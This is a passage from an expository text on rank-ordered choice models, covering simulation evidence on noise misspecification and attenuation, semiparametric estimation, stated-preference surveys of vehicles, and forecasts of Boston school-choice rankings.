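The full-ranking fit makes each option's actual probability of reaching the top two equal to the model's first-choice probability for that option plus the sum of its second-stage probabilities, weighted by how often the other options actually come first. Yan and Yoo explain the fit as matching each option's top-two probability in the model, which is only roughly right. Option 1 reaches the top two with probability 0.927, but the fitted model gives 0.938.

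Normal noise has a similar effect. Fitting the model to first choices gives estimates of 2.326 and 1.304, and fitting it to full rankings gives 1.974 and 0.952. The full-ranking fit predicts that option 1 comes first with probability 0.667, compared with a true probability of 0.686.

### Why the estimates shrink

The skew of the Gumbel distribution explains the direction of the error. Gumbel noise rarely moves a good option to the bottom of a ranking, so under the model people identify the worst option more reliably than the best.

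If one of three equal options gains a small amount δ of systematic utility, its probability of coming first rises by 0.222δ with Gumbel noise, and its probability of coming last falls by 0.278δ. With normal noise of the same variance, both change by 0.220δ. First choices under normal noise are therefore almost what the Gumbel model predicts, but last places are more random than it predicts. When differences in utility are small, fitting the Gumbel model to data with normal noise gives estimates about 1% too low from first choices and about 15% too low from full rankings.

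Noise with a long left tail distorts first choices much more, because a poor option then seldom gets a large enough positive draw to take first place from a good one. *Random Utility Models with Skewed Random Components* simulated 10,000 choices among eight options with mirror-image Gumbel noise and fitted the usual first-choice model. The three estimated weights were 1.48, 2.99 and 1.49, each about 50% too high, so their ratios were close to the true ones.

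If only ratios matter, full rankings can give better estimates than first choices even when the model assumes the wrong noise distribution. In the uniform-noise example, the true ratio of the two utilities is 2. The estimate is 2.09 from full rankings and 1.74 from first choices.

In that example, fitting to full rankings also gives better predictions when the set of options changes. If option 1 is removed, people prefer option 2 to option 3 with probability 0.719. The full-ranking fit predicts 0.707. The first-choice fit predicts 0.781, even though it exactly matches the first-choice shares for the original set.

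### Careful people who fail a consistency test

Researchers often use a likelihood ratio test to check whether lower ranks are reliable. They fit the model once with the same weights at every stage and once with separate weights for each stage. If the model with separate weights fits much better, the researchers conclude that people did not choose their lower ranks in the same way as their first choice. The usual version of the test should give a false alarm in 5% of samples.

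Yan and Yoo applied this test to simulated people who all ranked consistently. They used five noise distributions with equal variance, one of them a mixture of two normal distributions with two separate peaks, and drew 10,000 samples for each setting. In one experiment, 500 people ranked five options with three features, and the true weights were 1, −1 and 1. The average estimates of the first weight were:

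| Noise | First choice | Top 2 | Top 3 | Full ranking | Samples that failed the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gumbel | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 5% |
| Uniform | 1.08 | 0.95 | 0.89 | 0.87 | 96% |
| Normal | 1.10 | 1.00 | 0.94 | 0.90 | 95% |
| Logistic | 1.11 | 1.03 | 0.97 | 0.93 | 94% |
| Two-peaked | 1.21 | 0.99 | 0.89 | 0.84 | 100% |

The last column shows results for the test on full rankings. With Gumbel noise, the test works as intended. With any of the other distributions, it nearly always fails people who made no mistakes in their rankings. Collecting more data makes this worse. In an experiment with three options and normal noise, 20% of samples of 100 people failed, compared with 78% of samples of 500. Yan and Yoo conclude that the test is better suited to checking IIA.

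Yan and Yoo also fitted a model that lets the amount of noise differ between stages. For uniform, normal and logistic noise in the five-option experiment, the estimated noise in the last stage was about one and a half times that in the first. An analyst could easily take this as a sign that people are less sure about options they dislike. The distortions shrank when Yan and Yoo increased the true weights relative to the noise.

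In the table, the weights estimated from first choices are too large and those from full rankings are too small, and neither is always closer to the truth. With normal noise, top-2 rankings happen to give almost exactly the right weights, but with logistic noise, top-3 rankings are closer. An analyst who does not know the noise distribution therefore cannot use this pattern to pick the best number of ranks.

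A third experiment took its features from a real survey about electricity suppliers. Yan and Yoo treated the weights estimated from that survey's choices as the true weights and simulated 1,195 rankings of four suppliers. The true weight was 1.055 for a well-known supplier and −0.635 for each cent in the price per kilowatt-hour. People would therefore pay about 1.66 cents more per kilowatt-hour for a well-known supplier.

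With normal noise, the average estimate of the weight for a well-known supplier was 1.15 from first choices and 0.92 from full rankings. The price weight shrank too, so the implied premium changed much less. Across the four wrong noise distributions, the ratio of the average weights gives premiums of 1.71 to 1.78 cents from first choices and 1.58 to 1.63 cents from full rankings. All are within about 7% of the true premium, although almost 99% or more of the samples failed the consistency test, so the model can fail the test and still give a fairly accurate estimate of what people would pay.

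### Options that share noise

So far, every option has had its own independent noise. Shen, Guo and Bach (2026), in *Generalized Engression Models*, also tested a case where two options share noise. They compared the Plackett–Luce model with a neural network that takes a person's characteristics and random numbers as inputs and produces a ranking. Training adjusts the network until its simulated rankings resemble the observed ones, and doesn't require a formula for the probability of each ranking.

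In the experiment, simulated people each have five characteristics and rank four options. Every option has its own set of weights on those characteristics, and its true utility also contains a wave-shaped term that a weighted sum cannot reproduce. Two of the options have systematic utilities that differ by only 0.1, while the noise has a standard deviation of 1.

In the first setting, all four options have independent Gumbel noise, so the ranking formula is correct and the linear model is wrong only because it omits the waves. Shen and colleagues measured the error mainly by total variation distance, the largest difference between the true and predicted probabilities of any set of rankings. They also compared the log-loss on new rankings, the error in pairwise probabilities, and the agreement between each model's most probable ranking and the observed one.

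With 500 rankings, the linear Plackett–Luce model did better than the network because it has few parameters to learn and its noise distribution is correct. With 2,000 rankings, the two were close, though the linear model was still ahead in total variation distance. With 10,000, the network was ahead on all four measures because it could learn the curved utilities and had enough data to do so.

In the second setting, the twins receive the same noise draw 80% of the time. The slightly better twin then ranks above the other with probability 0.91, up from 0.53. The linear model was far from the truth at every sample size, and the network did better on all four measures with 2,000 or more rankings.

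More data cannot help the linear model here. The twins beat the other two options at nearly the same rate, so the model must give them nearly equal worths to match those rates. But with nearly equal worths, each twin would beat the other about half the time, and one twin actually beats the other 91% of the time. As the sample grows, the estimates converge to the best-fitting weights, but no weights can match all of these rates.

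More flexible utilities do not solve the problem either. Shen and colleagues replaced each straight-line effect with a smooth curve and kept the ranking formula. With shared noise, the curves reduced the total variation distance by only 0.003 to 0.004. With independent noise, they increased it by 0.014 at 500 rankings and reduced it by 0.002 at 10,000. The true waves depend on combinations of characteristics, which a separate curve for each characteristic cannot capture.

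The experiment shows that shared noise can make the model's predictions very poor, but it is a severe test because near-identical options share 80% of their noise. The network is also less useful for learning what people value, because it predicts rankings without estimating a weight for each feature.

### Estimating weights without a noise distribution

Another approach keeps the feature weights and drops the noise distribution. Yan and Yoo (2019), in *Semiparametric Estimation of the Random Utility Model with Rank-Ordered Choice Data*, propose a maximum-score estimator. For any candidate weights, it orders each person's options by systematic utility and counts how many pairs are in the same order as in that person's ranking. The estimate is the set of weights with the highest total count:

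maximise Σ (number of observed preferences "i over j" for which β·xᵢ > β·xⱼ)

The sum runs over people. With full rankings, maximising it is the same as maximising the average rank correlation between systematic utilities and observed rankings. Multiplying all the weights by the same positive number does not change the count, so the method estimates only their ratios. Yan and Yoo fix the absolute value of one weight at 1 and estimate its sign and the other weights.

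The main assumption is that, of any two options, the one with the higher systematic utility is more likely to rank above the other. For full rankings, this holds if the difference between any two noise terms has a median of zero, whatever the options' features. Independent Gumbel, normal and uniform noise all meet this condition. It can also hold if some people's choices are noisier than others' or if options share noise, as the twins do.

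This robustness requires full rankings. With only first choices, an option with unusually variable noise can come first more often than a better option that would beat it in a direct comparison. In one of Yan and Yoo's simulations, an option's noise increased with its second feature. The maximum-score estimate of that feature's weight was off by about 22% with first choices and 8% with top-2 rankings, but by almost nothing with full rankings.

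Yan and Yoo's method can also handle feature weights that vary between people if the weights vary symmetrically around the median, as they did in the paper's simulations. Yan and Yoo say that each person's deviation from the typical weight only needs to have a median of zero, but that is not enough. Suppose 60% of people don't care about a feature and 40% give it a weight of 3. The median weight is zero. But if two options differ only by one unit of the feature, and the noise is Gumbel, 68% of people prefer the option with more of it, so the method would find a positive weight.

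Another assumption, that at least one feature varies continuously and without limit even when the others are held fixed, is harder to meet in surveys. Many surveys, including the electricity survey, use only a few prices. If all features have only a few levels, a small change in the weights usually leaves every predicted order the same, so a range of weights ties for the highest score. When Yan and Yoo simulated this case, the range was narrow for the weight of a feature but much wider for the constants that gave each option its own baseline utility.

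The method also needs a lot of data. Its error shrinks with the cube root of the number of people, so halving it takes eight times as many people, compared with four times for maximum likelihood. A smoothed version replaces the all-or-nothing count with a gradual score. With the smoothness assumed in the simulations, halving the error takes between five and six times as many people. Its estimates are also normally distributed in large samples, which makes confidence intervals easy to calculate.

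Yan and Yoo compared the methods in six simulated designs, with four options and 1,000 samples of 500 or 1,000 people. With full rankings, the bias of the maximum-score estimate of the main weight was below 3% in every design. The likelihood methods could produce large errors when their assumptions failed. In a design where some people's choices were much noisier than others', the estimate of the weight from a model with flexible normal noise was off by 37% to 45%.

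When the noise really was Gumbel, the usual model was much more precise. With top-2 rankings from 1,000 people, the typical errors for a weight whose true value was 1 were:

| Method | Typical error | People needed for an error of 0.060 |
|---|---|---|
| Usual ranking model | 0.060 | 1,000 |
| Maximum score | 0.160 | about 19,000 |
| Smoothed maximum score | 0.113 | about 4,900 |

The values in the last column are extrapolated from the theoretical rates. The smoothed method's 95% confidence intervals were also slightly too narrow. In samples of 1,000, they contained the true weight 89% to 92% of the time.

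Because the method does not specify a noise distribution, it cannot predict how often people will choose an option. It can predict that more people will prefer one car to another, but not whether the split will be 51 to 49 or 90 to 10. A car maker would also need a model of the noise to forecast sales. The method is still useful for checking the ratios of weights from the usual model if the sample is large and one feature is continuous.

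### What simulated rankings leave out

Each simulated respondent has one fixed set of utilities and ranks the options by them without error. Real respondents may get tired, misread a price or fill in the last few places at random. The simulations show that assuming the wrong kind of noise is enough to cause attenuation, but they cannot show how much of the attenuation in a real survey comes from that assumption and how much from careless answers.

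These tests also cannot show what real noise looks like. Yan and Yoo chose the uniform and two-peaked distributions, and Shen and colleagues chose how often the twins share a draw. The sizes of the errors depend on these choices. A simulation based on a real survey, like the one with electricity suppliers, has realistic features and weights but invented noise.

New answers from people could help separate the two explanations. Suppose a survey produced the same rankings as the uniform-noise example. Under Gumbel noise, its first choices imply that option 2 beats option 3 with probability 0.78, but only 69% of people who rank option 1 first put option 2 second. The researchers could show a new group just options 2 and 3. If the noise is Gumbel and the first group was careless about second place, about 78% of the new group should choose option 2, because this is now their first choice. If the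 noise is uniform and everyone was careful, about 72% should. Around 400 answers would usually be enough to tell these percentages apart.

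## Surveys in which people rank described options

Unlike simulations, surveys provide answers from real people. Typically, an interviewer hands someone a card that describes a few products by price and other features, asks which one they would buy, and then asks which they would buy if that one were unavailable. Economists call the answers stated preferences because the respondents don't buy anything. Researchers have often used these surveys to study products not yet on sale, such as electric cars in the 1980s and 1990s.

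### Rankings of hypothetical cars

Beggs, Cardell and Hausman (1981) asked people to rank hypothetical vehicles from their descriptions. The vehicles had more than four features, including fuel cost. Each person gave only one ranking, according to *A Framework for Analyzing Rank Ordered Panel Data* (Dagsvik and Liu, 2006).

*Willingness to Pay for Electric Vehicles and Their Attributes*, a later study of demand, reports that the respondents came from households that owned several cars and had driving habits and backgrounds likely to favour an electric one. Even so, the predicted market share of electric cars was low. Limited range was the main objection, and a household with only one car would probably mind it even more. Tastes also varied widely, but with one ranking per person, it is hard to separate lasting differences in taste from noise.

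*Potential Demand for Alternative Fuel Vehicles* (Dagsvik, Wennemo and colleagues, 2002) used answers from 642 Norwegian residents, out of a random sample of 922 people aged 18 to 70. Each person ranked the three vehicles described on each of 15 cards. Half the respondents saw an electric, a liquid-gas and a petrol vehicle, and the other half saw a hybrid instead of the electric one. Everyone in the same half saw the same 15 cards. The cards gave price, top speed, driving range and fuel consumption, the features that had seemed most important in panel discussions and a pilot survey.

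They first fitted the basic model to all the rankings, with a constant for each technology and separate weights for six groups defined by age and sex. For women under 30, the weights were −2.53 per 100,000 kroner of price and 1.86 per 1,000 kilometres of range. Adding 100,000 kroner to the price therefore cuts a vehicle's worth by 92%, while adding 100 kilometres of range raises it by 20%. The ratio of the two weights implies that these women would pay about 7,400 kroner for the extra 100 kilometres.

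The basic model treats one person's 15 rankings as if they came from 15 different people. A second model lets an impression of a technology carry over from one card to the next:

U(t) = max( U(t − 1) − θ, β·x(t) + ε(t) )

The utility on card t is the higher of a new draw and a faded version of the utility on the previous card. A small θ means impressions fade slowly. The estimates of θ imply a correlation between neighbouring cards of roughly 0.06 to 0.38, depending on the group. Nobody had found a formula for the probability of a series of full rankings under this model, so Dagsvik and colleagues fitted it to first choices only and could then test it by predicting the second and third places.

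A third model, also fitted to first choices, adds personal tastes. Each person has their own taste for each technology, drawn from a normal distribution and constant across all 15 cards. For the men who saw electric vehicles, the electric vehicle took each place in the following percentages of rankings:

| | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observed | 40.0 | 20.3 | 39.7 |
| Basic model, fitted to full rankings | 32.6 | 32.1 | 35.3 |
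| Carry-over between cards, fitted to first choices | 41.3 | 32.5 | 26.2 |
| Carry-over and personal tastes, fitted to first choices | 40.1 | 22.6 | 37.3 |

These men tended to put the electric vehicle either first or last. The first two models predict that it comes second about a third of the time, even though the basic model was fitted to the second choices. The third model comes much closer because in it, a man who dislikes electric vehicles dislikes them on every card, in both his first and second choices.

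The third model also fits the first choices much better than the basic model fitted to the same data. It raises the log-likelihood, summed over the six groups, from −8,724 to −6,024, with only five more unknowns per group. Once the model includes personal tastes, the estimated carry-over between cards almost disappears, because the apparent fading impression was mostly a lasting difference in taste.

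Dagsvik and colleagues report that only six of the third model's 24 predicted shares for second and third place are off by more than two standard deviations, all of them for third place. This test is lenient because the standard deviations are as wide as if each person had ranked only one card. The true uncertainty is probably smaller, since 15 rankings from one person contain more information than one.

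The second choices were clearly not random. If the men had picked at random between the two vehicles left after their first choice, the electric vehicle would have come second in 30% of rankings instead of 20%. Tastes estimated from first choices alone also predicted the second-place shares well. So in this survey, differences between people explain the basic model's poor predictions better than careless second choices do. But ranking three vehicles is easy, and this finding may not hold for longer lists.

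The choice of model also affects the estimated trade-offs. For women under 30, the third model raises the estimated value of an extra 100 kilometres of range from 7,400 to about 11,000 kroner. It predicts that if four vehicles differed only in technology, 36% of these women would choose the electric one. If the electric vehicle's range fell from 500 to 100 kilometres while the others stayed at 500, that share would fall to 15%.

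Other surveys found that range was worth more. *Consumer valuation of changes in driving range* (Dimitropoulos, Rietveld and van Ommeren, 2013), a meta-analysis of studies of electric and other alternative-fuel cars, found that people would pay an average of 66 to 75 dollars for each extra mile, or roughly 4,100 to 4,700 dollars per 100 kilometres. The Norwegian figure is well under half of that at mid-1990s exchange rates. The comparison is rough because the studies covered different years, countries and types of car.

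### When one option is to buy nothing

Dagsvik and Liu ran a similar survey in Shanghai in the summer of 2001, when few families there owned a car. Interviewers visited 100 households and showed each household 15 cards. The options were to buy a petrol car, an alternative-fuel car or no car. The cards gave each car's price, power, fuel consumption and number of seats.

"Not buy" came first in 1,007 of the 1,500 rankings. Dagsvik and Liu left out the second choices in these rankings, about two thirds of all second choices, because people who could not afford a car might find it hard to rank two cars and so answer more erratically. This does not bias the estimates if the model is correct, because whether a second choice was left out depended only on the first choice, which stayed in the data.

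Their model allows the noise terms for the two cars to be correlated, since someone who likes driving will find both cars more attractive than someone who doesn't. The estimated correlation was 0.73, many standard errors from the zero that the ranking formula assumes. Those standard errors are too small, because this version of the model treats one household's 15 answers as independent, but they would have to be several times larger to make a correlation of zero plausible. The problem of the two buses therefore also arises in an ordinary survey whenever some options are purchases and another is to buy nothing.

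The fitted weights were mostly plausible. An extra litre of fuel per 100 kilometres had the same effect on utility as paying about 50 yuan more per month for the car. More power made a car more attractive, while the number of seats had no clear effect.

### Weights that change with the number of ranks

If the model is correct, leaving out the lower ranks makes the estimated weights less precise but does not change them systematically. In several studies of real surveys, however, the estimates changed significantly as the researchers added lower ranks. Yan and Yoo trace this finding to a 1982 paper by the marketing researchers Randall Chapman and Richard Staelin, who were among the first to report it. One way to decide how many ranks to use is therefore to add them one at a time and stop when the weights begin to change.

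Hausman and Ruud (1987), in *Specifying and testing econometric models for rank-ordered data*, developed formal tests of whether the top and bottom ranks are compatible with the same model. One approach, the Hausman specification test, compares the weights b₁ estimated from first choices with the weights b estimated from full rankings:

H = (b₁ − b)ᵀ (V₁ − V)⁻¹ (b₁ − b)

V₁ and V are the covariance matrices of the two estimates. If the model is correct, both estimates converge to the same weights, and H follows a chi-squared distribution with as many degrees of freedom as there are weights. H uses the difference between V₁ and V because the full-ranking estimate makes the best use of the first choices.

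Suppose the estimated price weight is −1.10 from first choices (standard error 0.11) and −0.90 from full rankings (standard error 0.06). The standard error of the difference is √(0.11² − 0.06²), or about 0.092. The gap of 0.20 is 2.2 standard errors, and a gap at least that large would occur by chance about 3% of the time.

Hausman and Ruud observed that the weights often shrink steadily as lower ranks are added, as if the noise were greater at each successive stage. This is the pattern called attenuation. They responded with a model that gives each stage its own noise scale:

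P(1, 2, …, m) = ∏ₖ exp(σₖ β·xₖ) / [exp(σₖ β·xₖ) + … + exp(σₖ β·xₘ)]

The first scale factor, σ₁, is fixed at 1, so if σ₂ is one half, the noise at the second stage is twice as large as at the first. With five features and ten options, this model has 13 unknowns (five weights and eight scale factors), while a model with separate weights at every stage has 45.

If an analyst ignores the extra noise, the weights can shrink by very different amounts. In the running example, the true weights are 0.69 and −0.69. If the noise doubles at the second stage, fitting the usual model to full rankings gives weights of 0.45 and −0.65 with unlimited data. The first weight shrinks by about a third and the second by 7%. A usually ranks first, which leaves a second-stage choice between B and C. These two differ only in the first feature, so much of the evidence about the first weight comes from the noisier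 stage.

Taking ratios of the weights does not always solve the problem. In this example, the two features have equal and opposite effects, but the fitted model makes the first look about 30% less important than the second. An analyst could easily conclude that people care about different things when choosing their second-best option, even though only the noise has changed.

### Ten kinds of sushi

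The sushi survey has a much longer list than the Norwegian one. Zhao and colleagues found that the model predicted the survey's rankings best after learning from only the top six or seven places. They described each kind of sushi by its price, how oily it is, how often people eat it and how often shops sell it. In another version, they let the weights depend on each person's sex, age and time taken to fill in the questionnaire.

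Each of the 130 runs fitted the model to 4,000 rankings and predicted the other 1,000, with the split of the data varying between runs. The main measure was the percentage of pairs of options that the model put in the same order as the person did. Adding features of the people usually improved predictions, but could make them worse when the model had several groups and only a few ranks to learn from.

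Learning from the lowest places made the predictions worse overall, even though the test counted all 45 pairs in each ranking, including pairs of kinds near the bottom.

The lower accuracy means that the lower places must have changed the weights relative to one another. Attenuation alone, which shrinks all the weights by the same percentage, would leave the predicted order of every pair unchanged. The ratios could have changed because people judge disliked sushi by different features, but the running example shows that extra noise at the bottom of the rankings can also change them.

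The sushi weights are better suited to prediction than to explaining taste. People presumably eat a kind of sushi often because they like it, and shops stock what sells. A chef therefore could not learn what makes sushi good from a large weight on how often it is eaten or stocked.

### Competing explanations

According to Yan and Yoo, the usual explanation for unstable weights is that people find it easier to say what they like best than to rank the other options. Ranking many options is tiring, and people may care little about the order of options they would never choose. If everyone becomes less certain further down the ranking, all the weights at a given stage should shrink by the same factor, as in the model with separate noise scales.

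Dennis Fok, Richard Paap and Bram van Dijk (2012) instead suppose that people differ in their ability to rank. In their model, some people can rank every option, while others can rank only the top few and put the rest in a random order. If pₖ is the share of people who can rank k options, the probability of a ranking is

P(1, 2, …, m) = Σₖ pₖ × (product of the first k stages) / (m − k)!

The factorial is the number of possible orders of the remaining options. In the running example, suppose half the people can rank all three options and half can pick only the best. The ranking A, B, C then has probability ½ × 8/21 + ½ × 4/7 × ½ ≈ 0.333, compared with 0.381 if everyone can rank all three.

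When the options are fairly similar, this model is hard to tell apart from one in which everyone's noise increases. After A has come first, B beats C with probability 0.583 if half the people order them at random, and 0.586 if everyone's noise is doubled. If B had 100 times the worth of C, the probabilities would clearly differ, at 0.75 and 0.91, because random ordering produces mistakes even when the answer is obvious, while doubled noise rarely does. A survey could therefore help distinguish the two models by including pairs in which almost everyone should prefer the same option.

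Moshe Ben-Akiva and colleagues (1992) allowed for a more fundamental change, in which people use different decision rules at different ranks. Someone might choose a favourite car for its performance, for example, then rank the others by price. The weights would then change relative to one another, and some could grow while others shrank. Ben-Akiva and colleagues found that the constants for particular options sometimes grew as the other weights shrank.

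However, this pattern can appear without a change in decision rules. Everyone in Yan and Yoo's example with uniform noise uses the same rule throughout, yet they reproduced the pattern by measuring the other options' utilities relative to option 2. When they added the second choices, the constant for option 1 rose from 0.940 to 0.963, while the constant for option 3 shrank in magnitude from −1.273 to −0.882.

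The simulations in the previous section showed that the wrong noise distribution can cause attenuation even when everyone ranks carefully. In a study of ranking data, Nair, Bhat and colleagues argue that a model with normal noise makes better use of rankings, and that the attenuation may come from fitting the wrong model rather than from the mental effort of ranking.

### Why the weights cannot change within one draw

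Letting the weights or noise scale differ between stages also changes how the ranking formula can be interpreted. In the usual model, a single draw of utilities can produce the whole ranking. Yan and Yoo point out that no noise distribution makes this possible when each stage has its own weights.

The running example shows why. With one draw, B ranks above C whenever its utility is higher, so A's features cannot affect the probability that this happens. Now double the noise at the second stage. B ranks above C either by coming first or by coming second after A:

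P(B above C) = 2/7 + 4/7 × 0.586 ≈ 0.62

The probability would be 0.67 if A were so bad that it almost never came first, because people would nearly always compare B and C at the reliable first stage. It would fall to 0.59 if A were so good that it almost always came first, because the comparison would then move to the noisier second stage. The order of B and C therefore depends on A, which is impossible with a single draw unless the noise depends on the options' features.

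Such models instead describe a person who makes a new choice at each stage, with new noise and possibly new weights. This may be realistic, since respondents often answer one question at a time. But if the weights differ between stages, the analyst must decide which to use for a forecast. The first-stage weights are the natural choice for predicting which car people will buy from the full range. The later weights describe how people choose after their favourite has been removed, which may differ from how they would choose if it had never been offered.

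### How much to ask people to rank

Economists have also used ranking surveys to value environmental goods that nobody buys or sells, such as a landscape. *Estimation of Stated Preferences from Incomplete Rankings* (Bergland, 1993) reports that people in these surveys typically had to rank a very large number of options, many of which seemed alike. They often found the task very difficult, the fitted models were often poor, and the resulting values were questionable.

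Bergland suggests asking only for the few best options and possibly the few worst, because he thinks people can pick these out more easily than they can order the middle. The likelihood then sums the probabilities of all possible orders of the middle options. If people rank the best three and the worst two of ten options, for example, the remaining five have 120 possible orders. He sees the skewed noise as a major obstacle to using the worst options, because the Gumbel model gives different probabilities to rankings built from the top and from the bottom.

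In the Norwegian survey, people answered just two short questions on each of 15 cards. This repetition let Dagsvik and colleagues measure how much tastes differed between people, which would have been much harder with one long ranking per person. It may also have tired people out. Everyone in a group saw the same cards, so the researchers could not gain precision by varying the features more widely.

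Researchers can also check whether being asked to rank changes what people put first. They randomly assign some respondents to choose one option from a set and others to rank the same set, then compare the choices with the top-ranked options. Alejandro Caparrós and colleagues (2008) compared the two kinds of question, and Yan and Yoo cite their study to support the claim that a survey can collect a ranking as easily as a choice. If the two groups' answers agree, the ranking task has probably not distorted first choices. Agreement would not show that the lower ranks are reliable, because the respondents who only choose give no lower ranks to compare.

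### From answers to purchases

*Potential Demand for Alternative Fuel Vehicles* (Dagsvik, Wetterwald and Aaberge, 1996), an earlier paper on the Norwegian survey, explains why the survey used hypothetical vehicles. Electric cars were hardly on the market, so there were no sales to study. A survey can describe a new product in detail and collect a whole ranking, while a purchase reveals only the buyer's first choice. The drawback is that a careless answer has no consequences for the people surveyed, and they may not behave the same way in a real market. The paper cites a few studies in which stated preferences matched real choices well, but notes that research on the question was rare.

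The wording also limits what the answers can predict. For the Norwegian question, people had to suppose they were buying a new vehicle and could choose only from the three on the card. Their answers can help predict which kind of vehicle buyers will choose, but not how many people will buy one. The Shanghai survey avoided this problem by including "not buy" as an option, but its respondents still did not have to pay for their choices.

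People also have to guess at anything the card leaves out. The Norwegian cards did not mention recharging time, emissions or vehicle size, although the interviewers gave some background to make the new technologies seem competitive. The third model predicts that, if the listed features were the same, 70% to 72% of women and 50% to 53% of men would prefer an electric vehicle to a petrol one, depending on age. Dagsvik and colleagues suggest that the men may have had more doubts about whether batteries would improve. The constant for electric vehicles would then partly measure what people believed about the technology, and it could change once they had driven one.

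Survey estimates of trade-offs between listed features carry over to a real market more easily than survey estimates of market share. If real buyers have the same tastes as survey respondents but choose more carefully, they will pay the same amount for an extra 100 kilometres of range, but the better car will win a larger share of sales. To predict that share, a car maker would need to know how noisy real purchases are, and it cannot learn this from hypothetical rankings.

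## Rankings with real consequences: schools, ballots and races

In many cities, each family gives the school district a ranked list of schools, and the district uses the lists to assign places. Families may have to live with the result for years, unlike people who rank hypothetical cars. Researchers can fit the ranking model to these lists, with features such as the distance from home to school. When a district changes its rules, they can also check whether the model correctly predicted what families would do.

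Many districts use a procedure called deferred acceptance. Each child first applies to the top school on the family's list. A school with too many applicants provisionally keeps those with the highest priority, such as children with an older sibling there, and rejects the rest. The rejected children apply to the next school on their lists, and each school compares them with the children it is already holding. This continues until no rejected child has a school left to try. If a family can list every school without effort or penalty, it never gains by giving a false order, so the lists look like good evidence of what families want.

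### The Boston forecasts

In 2014, Boston changed which schools each family could rank. The city previously had three zones, and families chose mostly within their own. The new plan gave every address its own list of all schools within a mile and the nearest schools with good test results. For K1, an optional kindergarten year, the average applicant lost 16 schools, kept nine and gained two or three.

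The economists Parag Pathak and Peng Shi published their forecasts in *Demand Modeling, Forecasting, and Counterfactuals, Part I* (2014), before they had any lists from the new system. They therefore could not adjust the models to fit the outcome. They reported how the forecasts had done in *How Well Do Structural Demand Models Work* (2018), which compares three models:

- The basic model is the Plackett–Luce model with features, plus a free constant for each school.
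- The mixed model also lets some weights vary between families, including those on distance, test scores and the school's racial make-up. Pathak and Shi chose its features in advance but could not finish fitting it before the reform.
- The rule of thumb has no noise and no weights to estimate. Children stay at their current school if they can, then follow a sibling. After that, families prefer schools in a higher test-score tier and, within a tier, the nearest school. Children learning English look for a suitable language programme before considering tiers.

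In the basic model fitted to the 2013 lists, having a sibling at a school multiplied its worth by about eight. For a white or Asian family in an area with a median income of $50,000, each extra mile of walking distance cut a school's worth by about 42%, so having a sibling there made up for nearly four extra miles.

Because the free constants absorb each school's average test score, the model can estimate whether families in richer areas put more or less weight on test scores than other families do, but not how much families value them overall. Even these differences may have other causes. Pathak and Shi warn that an apparent taste for schools with many white and Asian pupils could reflect reputation or neighbourhood safety. The estimated weight on distance could be similarly misleading if some families moved to be near a school they liked.

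The table shows how well each model predicted the new lists, given the children who actually applied. K2 is the following year, when compulsory schooling starts. The last measure for each grade is the share of first choices that would have to move to another school for the predicted distribution to match the actual one, averaged over neighbourhoods.

| | Rule of thumb | Basic model | Mixed model |
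|---|---|---|---|
| K1: wrong first choice | 59% | 54% | 53% |
| K1: wrong order of a pair | 28% | 23% | 23% |
| K1: misplaced first choices | 41% | 20% | 21% |
| K2: wrong first choice | 33% | 32% | 33% |
| K2: wrong order of a pair | 14% | 12% | 13% |
| K2: misplaced first choices | 22% | 15% | 15% |

The basic model was only slightly better than the rule of thumb at predicting an individual family's first choice, but much better at predicting how many families would choose each school. This is because the model's noise spreads similar families in a neighbourhood over several schools, while the rule of thumb sends them all to the same one. K2 is easier to predict because many applicants already attend a school and want to stay.

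The mixed model did no better than the basic one, even though its estimates showed large differences in taste. The 2013 weight on distance had a standard deviation of 0.41 across families, around an average of −0.67 for the baseline group. Pathak and Shi think their detailed data on each family may have left little for the varying weights to explain.

### What went wrong in the forecasts

The city wanted to know where children would end up as well as what families would list. One target was each neighbourhood's access to good schools: the chance that an average child would get a place in one of the top two tiers if the family ranked all such schools first. This depends on how many other children apply, so Pathak and Shi also had to forecast the applicants. The typical errors, in percentage points, were:

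| | Rule of thumb | Basic model | Mixed model |
|---|---|---|---|
| K1, forecast applicants | 26 | 13 | 13 |
| K1, actual applicants | 22 | 5 | 6 |
| K2, forecast applicants | 13 | 15 | 14 |
| K2, actual applicants | 22 | 12 | 12 |

For K2, the rule of thumb beat both statistical models in the published forecasts because its errors about families' choices happened to offset the errors in the applicant forecast. With the actual applicants, its error rose from 13 points to 22.

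The applicant forecast was wrong in several ways. Pathak and Shi expected 1,482 children to continue from K1 into K2, but 2,051 did, partly because the district had changed some programme codes between grades. The number of new applicants fell after years of increases. A new language test also halved the share of K2 applicants eligible for English-learner programmes, which even the enrolment staff had not foreseen.

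Changes in taste mattered much less. When Pathak and Shi refitted the basic model to the new lists, several weights changed but the error in access did not fall. The reform mostly removed schools from menus, and IIA implies a definite prediction for that case, so the old weights passed a fairly demanding test.

List length was a more important source of error. The forecasts assumed that everyone would rank ten schools, or every school on the menu if there were fewer than ten. Using the actual lengths cut the refitted model's error in access from 7 points to 3 for K1 and from 13 to 7 for K2.

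The models' prediction intervals were also too narrow. Even with the actual applicants, the basic model's 95% intervals contained the true outcome in only 36% to 79% of neighbourhoods, depending on the grade and the target. One likely reason is that the noise is independent across families, so it nearly averages out over thousands of them. The model doesn't account for events that change many families' lists at once, such as a sudden improvement in a school's reputation.

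Pathak and Shi then asked whether better forecasts might have led Boston to choose a different plan. They compared eight plans in pairs, by neighbourhood and target. The basic model's original forecast got the order wrong in 16% of comparisons, and the rule of thumb in 32%. Nobody could observe the outcomes of the seven plans Boston did not use, so Pathak and Shi judged both forecasts against the basic model refitted to the new data, which probably favours the basic model.

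### When a list is not a true ranking

The top-l formula treats the listed schools as a family's favourites, in order, and every unlisted school as worse. In their survey of school choice research, *Allocating Students to Schools*, Che, Grenet and He (2025) call this assumption weak truth-telling. They note that researchers often make it but that it has little basis in theory, because it treats the length of a list as unrelated to the family's preferences.

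A stricter assumption gives the length a meaning. *The Walras-Bowley Lecture* (2025) fits a model with Gumbel noise to lists of daycare centres and assumes that families list every centre they prefer to having no place, up to the maximum number allowed. Having no place is then one more option, with its own worth w₀. If a family lists r centres and stops before the limit, the probability of its list is

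∏ₖ wₖ / (w₀ + total worth of centres not yet listed) × w₀ / (w₀ + total worth of unlisted centres)

where the product runs over the r listed centres, and each one counts as not yet listed at its own stage. In the running example, let w₀ be 1. A family lists only A with probability 4/8 × 1/4 = 1/8. The formula treats the short list as evidence that the family would rather have no place than accept B or C.

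In Boston this would have been a mistake. Pathak and Shi omitted the outside option from their model because children often enrolled in schools that their families could have listed but didn't. After talking to parents and staff, they concluded that many families listed only a few schools because they felt sure of getting one of them.

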